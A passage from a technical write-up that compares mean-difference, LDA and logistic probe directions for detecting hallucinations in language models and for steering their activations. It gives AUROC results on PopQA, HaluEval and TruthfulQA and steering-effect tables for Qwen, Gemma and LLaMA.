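| Qwen | PopQA | 0.672 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.573 |

δ was the best of all the probes in one case, Qwen on PopQA, and the best linear probe on Qwen's other transfer. It was behind LDA on every Gemma and Llama transfer. Nobody could have predicted its success on Qwen from the validation data, where its AUROC was 0.541 and that of LDA was 0.696. PopQA is also an awkward test, because its questions are often ambiguous. The models often responded by asking for clarification, which the automatic grading counted as a wrong answer. A probe could thus do well partly by reacting to these requests instead of to factual errors.

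They also tested the probes at the end of the answer, without the word "True" or "False" that was appended in training. On Gemma, logistic regression scored 0.639 and LDA 0.587, but δ was not significantly above chance. On Llama, δ and LDA both scored about 0.56. None of the probes worked on Qwen.

The logistic penalty can't explain these differences, since C = 1 has almost no effect with at least 643,000 training examples. The amount of data mattered for LDA. On Llama, LDA trained on 20,000 examples scored 0.578 on HaluEval and 0.580 on PopQA, slightly below δ, which used the full training set. With all 1.22 million examples, LDA rose to 0.630 and 0.661. Shrinkage tuned on TriviaQA added another 0.010 and 0.008. So a covariance correction can hold up on new data, and regularization can improve its performance, but this experiment used far more labels than most researchers have.

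### When the mean difference itself changes

These methods all start from the class means in the training data, so they can all fail if the classes differ along another direction in the new data. Lee and colleagues found that the mean-difference directions for hallucinated answers in TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.15 with each other. The directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine of about 0.85, so a change of topic alone doesn't explain the mismatch between datasets.

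If δ has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that separates the new classes, it is close to useless for detection on the new data. Suppose δ separates the old classes by 1.5 standard deviations, and the new classes are equally far apart along their own direction. The new classes are then 0.18 standard deviations apart along δ, which lowers the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.55, assuming the spread along δ stays the same. Across six transfers, they found that a higher cosine went with a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.86.

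The direction also failed on answers that the model generated. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the δ from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 generated answers, and its cosine similarity with the δ of the generated answers was −0.095. Tuning the penalty on the original dataset would not fix this. Even after Lee and colleagues adapted logistic probes with 500 examples from the new dataset, the average AUROC on Mistral was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

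δ was the most reproducible direction in Gao and colleagues' resampling tests, but those tests drew every sample from the same dataset, so this stability doesn't guarantee that δ will hold up on a different one.

### Steering with a probe's direction

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it processes text, in order to change its behavior. If h is an activation and w a direction of length 1, one common form is

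$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

where a sets the strength of the push. A detector can use a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept, because subtracting it removes noise from the score. In steering, the same weight pushes that coordinate and may do nothing useful. In the two-coordinate example, the LDA direction (1, −0.95) has a cosine of 0.73 with δ, so 27 percent of the push along δ is lost. Belrose's result that δ is the worst-case optimal direction to add also gives a reason to expect it to steer well.

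Sadeghi and Becker tested the family of directions from LDA to δ. They compared the directions at push strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same small amount. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they had the model continue a review after "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones.

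Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives directions closer to δ than λ = τ, the best setting for detection. The table gives the steering effect as a share of the effect achieved with δ.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 74% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 80% | 112% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 107% | 103% |
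| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 121% | 129% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 142% | 151% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 127% | 116% |

Most of this pattern is explained by a simple model in which only the part of the push along δ matters. The effect should then be proportional to the cosine between w and δ, times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. Near the LDA end, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for δ. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, but they were too low for Gemma, where δ has a large component that is useful for neither detection nor steering.

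The separation between detection and steering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in all six combinations when the probe and the steering prompts used matching texts. The advantage of intermediate directions over δ was less stable. For sentiment, it was 27 to 56 percent in the main experiment, but with matching texts it vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 percent in Qwen. With matching texts, the direction at λ = τ steered Gemma's truthfulness 30 percent more strongly than δ, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had made δ much weaker.

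Results also vary by concept. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward saying "I don't know". Steering with δ made the models abstain on an additional 18 to 44 percent of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The probe's own direction did about as well in Qwen and Gemma but somewhat worse in LLaMA, where it raised abstention by 32 points, compared with 44 for δ.

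Regularization can considerably narrow the gap between detection and steering. For truthfulness in LLaMA, increasing λ from τ to 10τ lowered the detection AUROC by only about 0.007 but raised the steering effect from 21 to 74 percent of δ's. A researcher who needs one direction for both purposes could therefore use a stronger penalty than they would choose for detection alone. These directions came from 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews, so the best compromise may differ with few labels.

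### Lee and colleagues' test

Lee and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on one model (Qwen2.5-7B) with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. They added multiples of each direction at layer 18 and measured how often the model gave the true answer the highest likelihood. Steering along δ changed this share by 0.058 between the two extremes, and steering away from hallucination raised it. With a logistic probe's direction, the share stayed between 0.325 and 0.330 and didn't change steadily with steering strength.

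Ten random directions gave results between 0.321 and 0.342, so the logistic direction had no more effect than a random one. Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, who matched pushes by side effect, they matched them by length, which may have put the logistic direction at a disadvantage. But if a push 1.5 times as strong had 1.5 times the effect, the range would grow only from 0.005 to 0.0075. A much stronger L2 penalty would presumably have moved the logistic direction toward a mean difference and made it steer better, but they didn't report steering results for other penalties.

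### Steering with few labels

AxBench probably has the smallest training sets of any steering comparison, with 144 passages per concept. Sadeghi and Becker note that δ and a logistic probe detected concepts equally well there but had different effects when used to steer.

With 20 labels, the choice between the two may matter less, because a logistic probe can then point almost along the estimated δ and contain nearly the same noise. Suppose again that only the part of a push along the true δ changes the model's behavior. A direction estimated from n balanced labels then has, for a push of the same length, approximately this share of the full effect:

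$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2+\tfrac{4}{n}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}$$

For the earlier examples, with ‖δ‖ = 3 and a variance of 1 in each direction, this gives:

| Labels | Variance in 50 directions | Variance in all 4,096 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 10% |
| 200 | 95% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 72% |

Steering more strongly can make up for the lost effect, but it also amplifies the noise, which may cause side effects. Training on matched pairs should help more because it removes some of the noise from δ.
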